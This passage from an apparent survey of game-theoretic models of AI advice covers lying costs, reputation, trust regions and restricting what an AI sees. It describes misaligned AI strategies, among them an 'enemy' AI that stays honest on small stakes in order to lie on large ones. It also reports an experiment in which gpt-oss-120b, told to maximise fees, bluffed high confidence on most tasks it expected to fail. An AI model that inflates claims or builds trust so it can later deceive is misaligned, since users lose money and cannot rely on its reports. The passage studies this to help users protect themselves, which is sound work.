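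When the lying cost is tiny, the difference is real, and the result for unlimited claims is harder to accept as realistic. At k = 0.01 the exaggeration approaches 1,200 terabytes, and the AI's lying cost in very high states approaches b²/k, or 1.44, which is a hundred times what it would lose by being honest and believed. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, find the same pattern in a model where literal language describes the state only imperfectly. As the lying cost shrinks towards zero, communication becomes fully revealing, while the exaggeration and the sender's costs grow without bound. They remark that a sender in this position would probably refuse to communicate if it could.

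Full revelation depends on whether the AI's claims have a limit, not on whether the firm's needs do. Suppose the firm cannot need more than 100 terabytes, but the AI can name any figure it likes. With k = 0.0001, it could reveal every need exactly, claiming 4,900 terabytes when the need is 100. Its lying cost in state ω would be close to 2bω, the amount the AI burned in the earlier example of burned money, and would get closer as k shrinks. So even when k is tiny, an AI can establish its credibility by telling enormous lies, but it loses about as much as it would by burning money, a signal that has nothing to do with honesty.

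Bertomeu (2026) proves a related result for bounded states in *Private Languages*. Even a small cost of departing from a reference point that only the sender sees can bring communication close to full revelation. If that cost is exactly zero, the model reduces to cheap talk. As the cost parameter k approaches zero, the sender's expected cost approaches a fixed positive amount that depends on how much the sender gains by moving the receiver's action.

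An adviser that could avoid such costs by staying silent would presumably do so, and a firm that is told 4,900 terabytes is more likely to look for another adviser than to work out the true figure from it. The case of a moderate k, where revelation is full and the exaggeration is of the same order as the bias, seems a much better guide to what a lying cost can achieve.

### Credulous receivers have the same effect

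An adviser can behave as if it had a lying cost without any scruples at all, if some of its listeners take it literally. Suppose there is a chance q that the firm is credulous and buys whatever number m it hears, and a chance 1 − q that it reasons as before and buys a. The AI's messages are free. Its expected loss is

(1 − q)(a − ω − b)² + q(m − ω − b)².

Dividing by 1 − q leaves the AI's choices unchanged and gives

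(a − ω − b)² + k(m − ω − b)², with k = q/(1 − q).

This is the formula for a lying cost, except that the cost is now lowest when the AI claims ω + b instead of the truth, because that is the amount it wants a credulous firm to buy. Exaggerating beyond that point hurts the AI, since a credulous firm would then buy more than the AI wants. An even chance of meeting a credulous firm corresponds to k = 1. Kartik and colleagues add that the firm need not be credulous, as long as the AI thinks it might be.

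When the state has no upper or lower limit, the model has an equilibrium in which the AI claims ω + b/q. The exaggeration b/q is the sum of b, the extra amount the AI would like a credulous firm to buy, and b/k, the exaggeration caused by a lying cost. A firm that knows this subtracts b/q and buys exactly what it needs, while a credulous firm buys b/q too much. At b = 0.12, if one firm in ten is credulous, each credulous firm overbuys by 120 terabytes, although the AI would have preferred an excess of 12 terabytes. Each credulous firm is misled more when such firms are rarer, because the AI has to exaggerate further before the risk of meeting one restrains it.

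So the careful firm gets perfect information, while the credulous one is harmed by believing the inflated claims. This credibility differs from that of the honest recommendation at the start of the section, even though the mathematics is nearly the same. A user who can easily decode an AI's inflated claims has learned nothing about how it treats people who take them at face value.

When the AI advises one firm at a time, its expected loss is b²(1 − q)/q, which is 0.13 in the example and rises as credulous firms become rarer. Suppose instead that the AI advises many firms at once and its loss depends only on their average purchase, as it might for an operator interested in total sales. Its claim is again ω + b/q. A share q of the firms buys b/q too much and the rest buy the right amount, so the average excess is exactly b, which is the AI's ideal in every state, however few credulous firms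 there are.

Kartik and colleagues conclude from this that a rule forcing banks to separate their research from their sales business would protect credulous investors. If every investor were sophisticated, a bank's bias would only make its advice less informative, and the bank would want to separate the two without a rule. If some investors are credulous and the bank cares about the average response, it profits from the conflict of interest and doesn't want the separation. Sophisticated investors could decode the bank's advice with or without the rule.

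### What the receiver has to know

A cost of lying makes a claim credible only to a receiver who knows that the cost exists and roughly how large it is. The receiver needs to know its size more precisely for some decisions than for others.

In the recommendation game, the user needs to know only whether k is at least 1, and she does not need to be certain of it. Suppose lying costs vary from one AI to another, with every value from 0 to 2 equally likely, and she does not know her AI's cost. If she follows "X" every time, AIs whose cost is below 1 will lie when Y is better, and the others will not. "X" is then correct two times in three, which is enough for her to follow it, and she averages 0.75. Chung and Harbaugh also assume that the decision maker knows only how lying costs are distributed. In their model, fewer experts lie when lying aversion is stronger across the population.

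With a continuous scale, the firm has to know how much to discount each claim. Suppose it believes that the AI's cost of lying is k = 1 and subtracts 0.12 from every claim, but the true k is different. For needs in the middle of the scale, the AI will choose the exaggeration z that minimizes (z − 0.24)² + kz², which is z = 0.24/(1 + k).

| AI's true k | Exaggeration | What the firm buys |
|---|---|---|
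| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 too much |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 too much |
| 1 | 0.12 | the right amount |
| extremely large | 0 | 0.12 too little |

An AI with no lying cost gets exactly the purchase it wants. The firm then loses 0.0144, the same as if it had handed the decision to the AI. That is less than the 0.035 it would lose with two vague messages. The error is not disastrous at this bias, but the loss grows with the square of the bias.

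The last row is more troubling because an AI that always tells the truth does worse with this firm than one that lies without restraint. The firm discounts a true number as though it were inflated. The honest AI couldn't fix this by saying that it doesn't exaggerate, since an AI with no lying cost could say the same.

If the firm knows that the cost of lying varies between AIs but not which AI it is dealing with, it cannot work out the AI's true estimate exactly from the number reported. A report of 0.62 might mean 0.50 from one AI and 0.58 from a more scrupulous one. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses signals from senders who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can inflate the signal. As the stakes rise for senders, the signal reveals more about their ability to inflate it and less about what the receiver wants to know.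 Advice from an AI whose scruples are uncertain may therefore be least informative when the decision matters most to that AI.

The firm also has to know what the AI treats as the truth. In Bertomeu's model, the adviser bears a cost for departing from a private reference point, such as the output of an analyst's own valuation model. That reference point may be wrong, and a stricter penalty ties the report more closely to it, errors included. An AI with a very high lying cost and a poor estimate of ω will report that poor estimate.

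A higher lying cost can help when the receiver is uncertain about the AI's bias. Bertomeu and Cheynel extend their model to a receiver who doesn't know how much the sender gains from being believed. A sender with more to gain exaggerates more, so differences in that gain add noise to the reports. A higher lying cost reduces this noise, and in some cases both the sender and the receiver prefer lying to be costly.

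## Credibility from the wish to be believed again

An adviser with no aversion to lying may still tell the truth so that it will be believed later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an adviser whose motives the receiver does not know. The adviser is either a friend, which shares the receiver's goals, or an enemy, which has opposite goals. The receiver can judge the adviser only by its conduct, so even an enemy has a reason to give accurate advice until she trusts it enough to be misled.

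### Two decisions, with stakes of 1 and 5

Suppose an AI advises the same user twice on whether to take X or Y. Each time, the two options are equally likely to be the better one. The user gains the stake if she takes the better option, loses it if she takes the worse one and gets 0 if she takes neither. The stake is 1 the first time and 5 the second, and she learns how the first choice turned out before she makes the second. The AI is either a friend, which always tells the truth and gets the same payoff as she does, or an enemy, which gains what she loses and loses what she gains. She starts out 60 per cent sure that it is a friend.

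At the second decision the AI has no further trust to protect, so it lies if it is an enemy. The user still follows the advice if she is 60 per cent sure that the AI is a friend. If the AI lied the first time, she knows that it is an enemy and ignores its advice.

| Enemy's plan | First decision | Second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth, then lie | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lie at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |

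The enemy therefore tells the truth the first time. This helps the user, who gains 1 for certain instead of the 0.2 she would have gained on average if enemies had lied. But she learns nothing about the AI from the good advice, because a friend and an enemy would both have given it. She is still 60 per cent sure that the AI is a friend when the stake rises to 5. Even a hundred correct answers on small matters would not change this if an enemy would have given them all too.

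If the stakes were 5 and then 1, an enemy would get −4 by waiting and 5 by lying at once, so it would lie, and the user would learn which type of adviser she had. In this example, an enemy waits only if the second stake is at least twice the first. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, calls the improvement in a bad adviser's conduct the discipline effect and what the receiver learns about its type the sorting effect. The user gets only the discipline effect when the stakes are 1 and then 5, and only the sorting effect when that order is reversed.

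The two can also occur together. Suppose she is only 30 per cent sure that the AI is a friend. If every enemy told the truth at first, a correct answer would leave her trust at 30 per cent and she would not follow the second piece of advice, so an enemy would gain nothing by waiting. If every enemy lied at first, a correct answer would prove that the AI was a friend, and an enemy would want to give one. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth at first three times in seven. A correct answer then raises her trust from 30 to 50 per cent, only because some enemies have already revealed themselves by lying, and she follows the second piece of advice two times in five.

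People seem to protect their credibility in this way. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders in a laboratory joint venture had private information about returns and could recommend investing. They passed up some potentially profitable recommendations to keep their credibility.

### A well-meaning adviser with something to hide

In Sobel's model, an enemy adviser wants the opposite of what the user wants. It has no favourite option of its own, so a friendly adviser can tell the truth without arousing suspicion. Morris considered a bad adviser that always favours the same option, so a good adviser looks biased when it truthfully recommends that option.

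Suppose the AI has evidence about X and Y that points to the better option 75 per cent of the time. The user divides her money between the two. Her loss is the squared difference between the share she puts into X and the ideal share, which is 1 if X is better and 0 if Y is, so she does best to put into X a share equal to the chance that X is better. She thinks the AI is equally likely to be well-meaning, sharing her interests, or biased, always aiming to get more money into X. After she invests, she sees which option was better, and the AI then advises her on a new decision.

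If the biased AI cares equally about both decisions, it says "X" every time. Suppose the well-meaning AI reports its evidence truthfully. The user's trust then changes as follows.

| The AI said | The better option was | Chance that the AI is well-meaning (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.43 |
| X | Y | 0.20 |
| Y | X | 1 |
| Y | Y | 1 |

Trust in the AI falls when it says "X" and rises when it says "Y", whether or not it is right. If p is the initial trust and γ is the accuracy of the evidence, trust after a correct "X" is pγ/(pγ + 1 − p), which is always below p.

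A well-meaning AI whose evidence favours X therefore has to choose between helping the user now and being believed later. Saying "X" instead of "Y" reduces her expected loss on the present decision from 0.44 to 0.22, but raises her expected loss on the next one from about 0.188 to 0.206, because she will discount the AI's later advice. The AI is honest only if the next decision is no more than about twelve times as important as this one. In this model it values its reputation only because being believed lets it help her, so when it hides the truth, it does so to make its later advice more useful to her.

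Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first piece of advice carries no information in any equilibrium. When well-meaning advisers often say "Y" regardless of the evidence, "Y" means less, so a false "Y" does less harm and becomes more tempting. A biased adviser also loses its reason to say "X", since nobody would believe it. This total loss of information occurs only when the first decision is relatively unimportant.

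An AI that users suspect of pushing its operator's house brand could be in this position, and might recommend a rival's product to a customer who would be better off with the house brand. Chung and Harbaugh's unbiased experts behaved similarly within a single round, avoiding the option that a biased expert would favour.

The result depends on the user knowing which option a bad adviser would favour. If the user thinks a bad adviser is as likely to favour Y as X, a well-meaning one can report truthfully in this two-option game. The result also depends on the AI's evidence being imperfect. An AI that was never mistaken could keep its reputation by telling the truth, because the user could treat any wrong answer as proof of bias. Morris adds that a good adviser is more likely to distinguish itself from a bad one if it likes telling the truth for its own sake. A cost of lying can therefore protect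 honest advice from the adviser's concern for its reputation.

### Advisers who want to look able

An adviser may have no interest in the decision and want only to seem well informed. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that such an adviser usually does not report exactly what it knows, even though the truth will come out.

Their simplest case has two states and an expert whose evidence is right more often if she is able. She doesn't know her own ability. The evaluator later sees the state and thinks better of her if her report was correct. Let q be the chance that X is better before anyone looks at the evidence, and let α be the average accuracy of the evidence. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium exactly when

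1 − α ≤ q ≤ α.

Suppose X is initially 80 per cent likely, and α, the chance that an expert's evidence points to the right answer, is 0.7. If her evidence points to Y, she should still think X is 63 per cent likely. She will look better on average if she says "X", so she withholds the surprising evidence, which is what a decision maker would most like to have.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when evidence lies on a continuous scale, full honesty is impossible except in specially balanced cases. In their main examples, experts shift their reports towards what everyone expected, because an extreme prediction is more likely to look poorly informed. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, each equilibrium message covers a range of evidence, but here this vagueness does not depend on any disagreement about what the receiver should do.

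Experts who know their own ability instead have an incentive to exaggerate if the evaluator expects them to state their overall belief, because better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. Competition does not necessarily make experts more honest. If they care about their relative standing but their errors are independent, each has the same incentives as an expert alone, except in special cases such as contests in which only the best forecaster wins.

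### Changing one's advice or sticking to it

In these models each decision concerns a new question, so an adviser can change its recommendation without seeming to contradict itself. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) keeps the question the same while evidence accumulates. Its adviser guides a "guesser" over several rounds and may be unbiased or biased towards either of two answers. Never changing its advice may be a sign of bias, but changing it suggests that the adviser knew less earlier than it seemed to.

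In theory, neither suspicion should matter to a guesser with no information of her own. The two biases are equally likely and cancel out, so any chance that the adviser is unbiased makes its recommendation better than a coin toss. In the only equilibrium under the researchers' regularity conditions, unbiased advisers report truthfully and guessers always follow the recommendation.

This changes when the guesser has private information. Suppose half of all advisers are unbiased, and that an unbiased one is right 65 per cent of the time in the first round. Advice is then right about 57 per cent of the time, so a guesser whose own evidence is right 60 per cent of the time should trust that evidence when the two conflict. In later rounds, if her evidence points the other way, she may have good reason to reject an abrupt change in advice or a long run of identical advice.

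In the experiment, people had to guess the colour of a pot from which advisers had drawn balls. Guessers with no draws of their own followed the advice only about 75 per cent of the time. They followed it less after the advice changed and also after it had been repeated many times, though the theory predicts no distrust in either case. Giving guessers their own draws did not detectably lower their rate of correct guesses, because the draws helped them to reject bad advice. People followed automated advisers more readily. But those advisers were programmed to behave as the theory prescribes, so the result may be weak evidence about trust in a language model whose aims are unknown.

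### The Confidence Game

An AI agent often reports how confident it is that it can do a task, and its user relies on that report to decide whether to delegate the task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who knows neither the agent's honesty nor its ability. She sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates.

In the numerical version, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5, or pay the AI a fee of 0.1 and risk failure, so delegating is better for her if the chance of success is above 0.6. The AI succeeds at 85 per cent of the tasks that are easy for it and 15 per cent of the hard ones, and it knows which kind it faces. An able AI finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a less able one 20 per cent. The AI reports either high or low confidence. An honest AI reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports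 whatever it expects to earn the most in fees over two rounds, with a weight of δ on the first and 1 − δ on the second. The user chooses what is best for her in the current round and carries her beliefs into the next.

To see why honesty fails, suppose the user expects even strategic AIs to report truthfully, and thinks the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being honest and a 50 per cent chance of being able. If a strategic AI gets a hard task and reports low confidence, she does the task herself and the AI loses the fee. Because less able AIs get more hard tasks, her belief that it is able also falls to 20 per cent, and she will not delegate in the second round either.

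If the AI reports high confidence, it gets the fee, and her belief that it is able rises to 80 per cent. It will probably fail, but she thinks the task was easy, and every type of AI fails at easy tasks 15 per cent of the time. She therefore puts the failure down to bad luck and learns nothing about the AI's ability from it, and the AI collects a second fee. Because she expects honesty, the AI can bluff without losing her trust, so the honest equilibrium breaks down. In the last round the AI has even less reason to be honest, because it has no future trust to lose.

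Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. They consider only equilibria in which no other last round would be strictly better for both sides. Without that restriction, truthful reporting can be an equilibrium only where the AI's report doesn't affect the AI's own payoff.

Suppose the user has the same even beliefs but now expects every strategic AI to always report high confidence. One failure then ends her trust, while a low report convinces her that the AI is honest and secures the second fee. If δ is 0.5, an AI with a hard task expects 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.575 of a fee, from bluffing and 0.5 from telling the truth, so it bluffs. If δ is 0.25, it expects about 0.36 from bluffing and 0.75 from telling the truth, so it tells the truth. The AI bluffs when δ is above about 0.46.

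Below that point it still can't be fully honest, since bluffing would become free again. With these beliefs, it bluffs on about 65 per cent of hard tasks. One failure still ends the user's trust, while a low report leaves her undecided about trusting the AI in the second round, because it suggests that the AI is honest but less able. A more patient AI does not bluff less often. Instead, the user trusts it less often after a low report, so that the truth is worth no more to it than a bluff. (With some other beliefs, a failure is what leaves her undecided, and she forgives it more often when the AI is more patient.)

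More trust can lead to more bluffing. If the user is 90 per cent sure that the AI is honest, she will still trust it after a failure, so a strategic AI bluffs on every hard task however much it cares about the future. An AI may hide its confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of all AIs are honest. If she trusts the AI so little that she will stop delegating after the first round whether it succeeds or fails, a strategic AI bluffs every time, provided the first fee matters more to it than the second.

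### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the AI's position. The prompt stated the payoffs and the user's beliefs, and told the model that it was strategic and able and should maximise its total payoff. It also gave the model its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from a wrong estimate of that chance. Before choosing a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each one in each round. The researchers tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and δ, and for each combination they asked about an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times.

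The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 per cent of the easy ones. Where trust was sufficient and δ was 0.65, the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on only 72 per cent. Its restraint looks more like pessimism about the user than reluctance to misreport. Where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model stated a 68 per cent chance that she would, and it also underestimated how well her trust would survive a failure. When its stated payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95 per cent of the time.

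Another test used multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. It answered each question once on request and once inside the game.

| | Asked directly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.9 or more | 0.87 | 0.74 |

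The model's overconfidence doubled, and its reports became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of the change came from a fall in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain.

They then calculated how much the measured bluffing would reduce a user's gain, over two rounds, from using an AI instead of doing every task herself. Averaged over the 100 combinations, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68 per cent of the gain an honest AI would bring her. She would still suffer 71 per cent of this loss even if she knew exactly how often strategic AIs bluff, had correct beliefs about how many AIs are honest and able, and responded in the best way.

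Scepticism recovers so little because the report no longer reliably separates easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy, the user knows the AI is strategic, and the AI bluffs at the measured rate. A high report then implies a success rate of just under 60 per cent, which is not quite enough to justify delegating. The user's best option is to ignore the AI, and she recovers none of the 0.125 per task that honest reports would have been worth to her.

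Knowing how the AI reports can hurt a user who is wrong about which AIs she faces. If every AI is strategic and more than about 73 per cent are able, the credulous user in the calculation does better than one who knows the reporting rule but underestimates the AIs' ability. If fewer than 64 per cent are able, the credulous user would be better off with no AI.

These percentages depend on the experiment's design. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic AIs bluff on every hard task in the second. About two-thirds of the credulous user's loss falls in the second round, largely because of that assumption. They also applied the able model's behaviour to less able AIs, although in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told that it was less able. They calculated the user's results instead of testing people. The headline figures come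 from the prompt that led to the least manipulation; other prompts produced bluffing rates of up to 86 per cent and losses of up to 85 per cent. Above all, the experiment used one model and instructed it to play strategically. It shows how that model reports when told to pursue fees, but does not show how often deployed systems have such an aim.

### What carries an AI's reputation

With a human adviser, the same person builds the record, gives the next piece of advice and suffers if nobody believes it. For an AI, these roles can be separate. The dispositions that produce its advice belong to a particular model version, but users mostly remember the product's name, and the product may run on a different version next month. When trust collapses, the developer or operator loses the revenue.

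The version itself need not behave as though it wanted to be believed again. If its training rewarded each answer separately, it may give no weight to later conversations, which corresponds to a δ of 1 in the Confidence Game. A developer that expects to sell advice for years has a reason to train it to take later conversations into account, but only to prevent faults that users will notice and blame on the developer.

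Even a version that looks ahead has less reason to tell the truth when versions are replaced often. In the example with stakes of 1 and 5, suppose there is a chance z that a new version takes over before the second decision, and that the old version gains nothing from the new one's advice. An enemy then expects to get −1 + 5(1 − z) by waiting until the second decision to lie, and 1 by lying at once. It tells the truth the first time only if z is at most 0.6.

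Replacing an AI with a new version also makes old evidence less useful. Suppose the user is certain that the present version is a friend, and an update has an even chance of changing its dispositions. If 60 per cent of changed versions are friends, her trust should fall to 80 per cent after the update. If she keeps trusting the product name just as much through every update, she trusts each new version more than her evidence supports.

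Shared weights work in the opposite direction, at least in principle. When one model advises millions of people, each outcome is evidence about the same dispositions, and one exposed lie could make everyone stop trusting it, provided that users share what they find. Arghal and colleagues note that their single user could equally represent a large population with the same public information. Morris describes the opposite case, in which the next decision maker cannot see what happened to the last one. The adviser's reputation then does not change, so a biased adviser has no reason to restrain itself. A model is in the same position with other users when someone who had a bad experience does not report it.

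Even a pooled record would reveal the lies too late if many copies act at once. A thousand copies of an enemy could each lie about a decision with a stake of 5 before the first user found out, and a long record of honesty on small matters would have given users no warning.

Finally, reputation depends on feedback. In the same example, let f be the chance that the user finds out whether the first piece of advice was right. An enemy that lies at once now gets 1 + 5(1 − f), because an undetected lie leaves her trust intact. An enemy that waits still gets 4, so it tells the truth the first time only if f is at least 0.4. When the advice is about which of two insurance policies to choose, f could be close to zero.

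The Confidence Game adds that feedback can depend on trust. A user who stops delegating sees no further outcomes, so if she misjudges a good AI after one unlucky failure, she can't learn from its later work that she was wrong. She could delegate occasionally to learn more, but the user in the model considers only the current round, so she never does.

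## How far to rely on an adviser whose aims are unknown

A user who is unsure of an AI's aims can still benefit from its advice if she limits what it can lead her to do. Let p be the chance that the AI is aligned, meaning here that it truthfully reports what it knows. She might estimate p from tests, the operator's reputation or the AI's record. Given p, she has to decide which recommendations to follow, and how far, but not whether the AI is credible in general.

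### Biased and hostile advisers

In the recommendation game, suppose a misaligned AI always says "X". The calculation is the same as for the AI whose test results might not carry over, so the user should follow "X" if p is at least 1/3. Only an aligned AI says "Y", so she should follow "Y" however small p is.

Now suppose a misaligned AI is hostile and always recommends the worse option. Whichever option the AI recommends, its advice is right with probability p, so it is worth following only if p is at least 0.6.

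| p | If a misaligned AI always says "X", she follows | Her average payoff | If it is hostile, she follows | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "Y" only | 0.64 | neither | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | both | 0.75 | neither | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | both | 0.90 | both | 0.80 |

(If a hostile AI always lied and p were 0.2, she could do the opposite of what she was told and be right 80 per cent of the time. A hostile AI that expected this would tell the truth just often enough to make its messages worthless.)

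A biased AI is easier to rely on than a hostile one because it lies only in favour of one option, so the user can believe it when it recommends the other. A hostile AI has no favourite option, so neither recommendation is safe. If the user always believed "Y", the AI would say "Y" whenever X was better.

A misaligned AI does less damage if it is biased in an unknown direction than if it is hostile. If it is equally likely to say "X" every time or "Y" every time, its messages only add noise, and either recommendation is worth following once p reaches 0.2.

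A commission or an operator's instruction would normally bias an adviser without making it hostile to the user. Planning for a hostile adviser therefore seems too pessimistic for most commercial advice, but it doesn't require the user to know how the adviser's aims differ from their own.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out what a user should do if she wants the best guarantee against every possible form of misalignment. She knows p and how well informed the AI is, and she may have information of her own. An aligned AI reports its estimate truthfully. A misaligned one can send any message, and she assumes it will send the one that hurts her most.

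They prove that her best rule is always to take reports within some set, the *trust region*, at face value and combine them with her own information in the usual way. She treats any report outside the region as if it were the closest report inside it, where closeness depends on how much she would lose by acting on the wrong one.

Suppose she divides her money between X and Y. Her loss is again the squared difference between the share she puts into X and the ideal share, which is 1 if X is better and 0 if Y is. The AI reports the chance that X is better, and its honest estimate is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 per cent. Their equations then give these trust regions.

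| p | Reports she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none |
| 0.6 | 45 to 55 per cent |
| 0.8 | 33 to 67 per cent |
| 0.9 | 24 to 76 per cent |
| 0.99 | 8 to 92 per cent |

At p = 0.9, she puts 76 per cent of her money into X if the AI reports 99 per cent. She can believe moderate reports because a hostile AI doesn't make them. When it thinks X is the worse option, it does the most harm by claiming that X is very likely to be better. Reports above 76 per cent come from an aligned AI in about 21 per cent of all cases, and its estimate in those cases averages 88 per cent. They come from a hostile AI in another 5 per cent of cases, where the true chance that X is better averages only 25 per cent. Across both groups, the chance averages 76 per cent, so she treats any report above 76 per cent as if it were 76 per cent.

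The rule protects her fairly well. If misaligned AIs are hostile, she loses an average of 0.036 more than a user who knows the AI's honest estimate. The difference would be 0.058 if she believed every report and 0.083 if she ignored them all.

She also has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the advice. Dworczak and Smolin show that, under mild technical conditions, the rule is her best response to the most damaging strategy a misaligned AI could use. They nevertheless recommend fixing such rules in advance when people use AI for important decisions. In their example, a model reports the probability that a scan shows cancer. A hospital would act on intermediate probabilities as reported, but would treat a near-certain one as strong evidence that still needs a further test or a second reader.

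### How much alignment is enough?

With two possible states, advice can help in the worst case only if p is above one half. That bound assumes that even slight information would improve the user's decision. In the recommendation game, slight information is useless because the user can get 0.6 by walking away, so the threshold rises to 0.6.

With more states the threshold can be much lower. Suppose ten options are equally likely to be the best, and an aligned AI names the best one. To make the recommendation worthless, a hostile AI would have to ensure that it was right no more than one time in ten. It can't do this if p is above 0.1, because aligned AIs alone make the recommendation right more often than that. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold always lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of states. This helps only a user who can benefit from a small improvement in her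 odds. If she needs to be 60 per cent sure before acting, having ten options doesn't lower her threshold.

Following an adviser requires more trust when there are only two possible actions. Suppose a patient has to accept or refuse a treatment. Averaged over all cases, the treatment gains him 0.3 from those where it helps and loses him 0.1 from those where it harms, so without advice he accepts it and gets 0.2. If he follows an AI that can tell these cases apart, he gets 0.3 when it is aligned and −0.1 when it is hostile. He should therefore follow it only if p, the probability that it is aligned, is at least 0.75. If he has no information of his own, his best rule is generally to trust every message or none. The more strongly he already leans towards one action, the more trust he needs before advice can improve on it.

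The main weakness of this approach is that it loses an honest AI's most valuable messages, the surprising and confident ones. It may also give up more than necessary. At p = 0.5 in the recommendation game, a user who plans for hostility gets 0.6, but if the AI is merely biased towards X and she knows it, she can get 0.75. The user also has to estimate p, which is difficult because an AI can behave well in tests without being aligned.

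### Choosing what the AI is allowed to see

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) limits the AI earlier, by restricting the information it receives. In the model, a hospital knows what share of patients need a treatment, but not which ones. It gains 1 for each treated patient who needed the treatment and loses 1 for each who didn't. The hospital gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups, and the AI reports what share of each group needs treatment. The hospital treats a group if the AI reports that at least half its members need it. The hospital can't check the report for any single group, but together the reports must match the known overall share.

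Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out 40 per cent of them. The best and worst outcomes both occur when these are exactly the patients who need it. If the AI reports this truthfully, the hospital gains 0.4 per patient in the population. But the AI could instead report that none of them needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do, which agrees with the known total. The hospital would then treat the other 60 per cent, none of whom needs it, and lose 0.6 per patient.

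The hospital can limit the damage by using an attribute that picks out a smaller group. If the attribute picks out just under 20 per cent of patients, more than 80 per cent remain. Fewer than half of those remaining would need treatment, even if they included every patient who needs it, so the AI can't get the larger group treated.

| The attribute picks out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if p is |
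|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | below 1/2 |
| just under 20 per cent of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| 40 per cent of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | above 2/3 |

If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI can never get the larger group treated, and the middle option disappears. The hospital should then tell the AI nothing when p is below one half and let it pick out everyone who needs treatment when p is above one half. When patients fall into several known subgroups, the hospital should restrict the AI one subgroup at a time as p falls, ending with the subgroups in which the share of patients who need treatment is closest to 50 per cent.

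These results assume no limit on what the attribute might predict. Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital choose attributes whose predictive power it can bound. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment and p is 0.5. The best attribute then picks out about 16 per cent of patients, who might all need treatment, and leaves no group in which fewer than about 16 per cent need it. The attribute could therefore prove that a patient needs treatment but never that he doesn't. If the AI misuses the attribute, some of the patients treated by mistake will still benefit. With such attributes, the hospital in this example does better by consulting the AI whenever p is above about 0.29. But it must know the bounds before it knows how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

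In Dworczak and Smolin's model, too, the user should keep her own information from the AI, although an aligned AI could presumably use it to give better advice. A hostile AI that knew what she knew could choose the lie that would harm her most.

### An honest adviser who is doubted

A user's caution creates a problem for an adviser that is aligned with her. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studies such an adviser in a game with three actions, numbered 1 to 3, one of which is ideal for the user. She loses more the further her action is from the ideal one, and she takes action 1 unless she accepts advice to change. With probability p, the adviser shares her interests and knows which action is ideal. Otherwise it always recommends action 3.

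Write q₁ and q₃ for the chances that action 1 or action 3 is ideal. Suppose an aligned adviser always tells the truth. If she accepts a recommendation of 3, she gains two steps when 3 is ideal, which has probability q₃. She loses two steps when 1 is ideal and the adviser is the other kind, which has probability q₁(1 − p). (If 2 is ideal, actions 1 and 3 are equally far from it.) So she accepts only if

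q₃ ≥ q₁(1 − p).

If this condition fails, she accepts a recommendation of 2 and rejects one of 3. An aligned adviser that knows 3 is ideal should then recommend 2, because recommending 3 would leave her at action 1. A test that compared the adviser's words with the facts would classify this as a lie, even though it is the most helpful recommendation available. An adviser with a very high lying cost would truthfully recommend 3 and leave her worse off.

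In Ballyk's experiment, q₁ was 9/20, q₃ was 4/20 and p was 1/3. Receivers would have needed p to be at least 5/9 to accept a recommendation of 3. On average, 70 per cent of them accepted 2 and rejected 3, as the theory predicts. But only 21 per cent of advisers gave the best advice in the first round, while 63 per cent told the truth. After 20 rounds, with feedback each time on how the receiver would have responded, the share giving the best advice had risen only to 45 per cent.

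Ballyk concludes that the advisers could work out the best advice but didn't think about how the receiver would react unless something prompted them to. In an extra round, they could choose separate advice for each way the receiver might respond, and 78 per cent chose the best advice for a receiver who would reject 3. In another treatment, having to predict the receiver's behaviour before some of the rounds also made advisers more likely to advise well. A dislike of lying therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason some advised badly. The subjects were people, and a language model might fail in a different way.

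An aligned adviser needs to shade the truth partly because the receiver can only accept a recommendation of 3 or stay at 1. Given the odds in the experiment, her best response would be to move to 2 if she could, and the adviser would then lose nothing by telling the truth. A trust region works the same way, in that the user scales down an extreme report instead of rejecting it, so an honest AI doesn't have to scale it down for her.

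### When the adviser may know nothing

An AI can also mislead by answering a question when it doesn't know the answer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that takes no account of the truth, and argued that it is a greater enemy of the truth than lying. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) tests this claim in Crawford and Sobel's model by adding a chance that the sender knows nothing and wants only a high action or only a low one.

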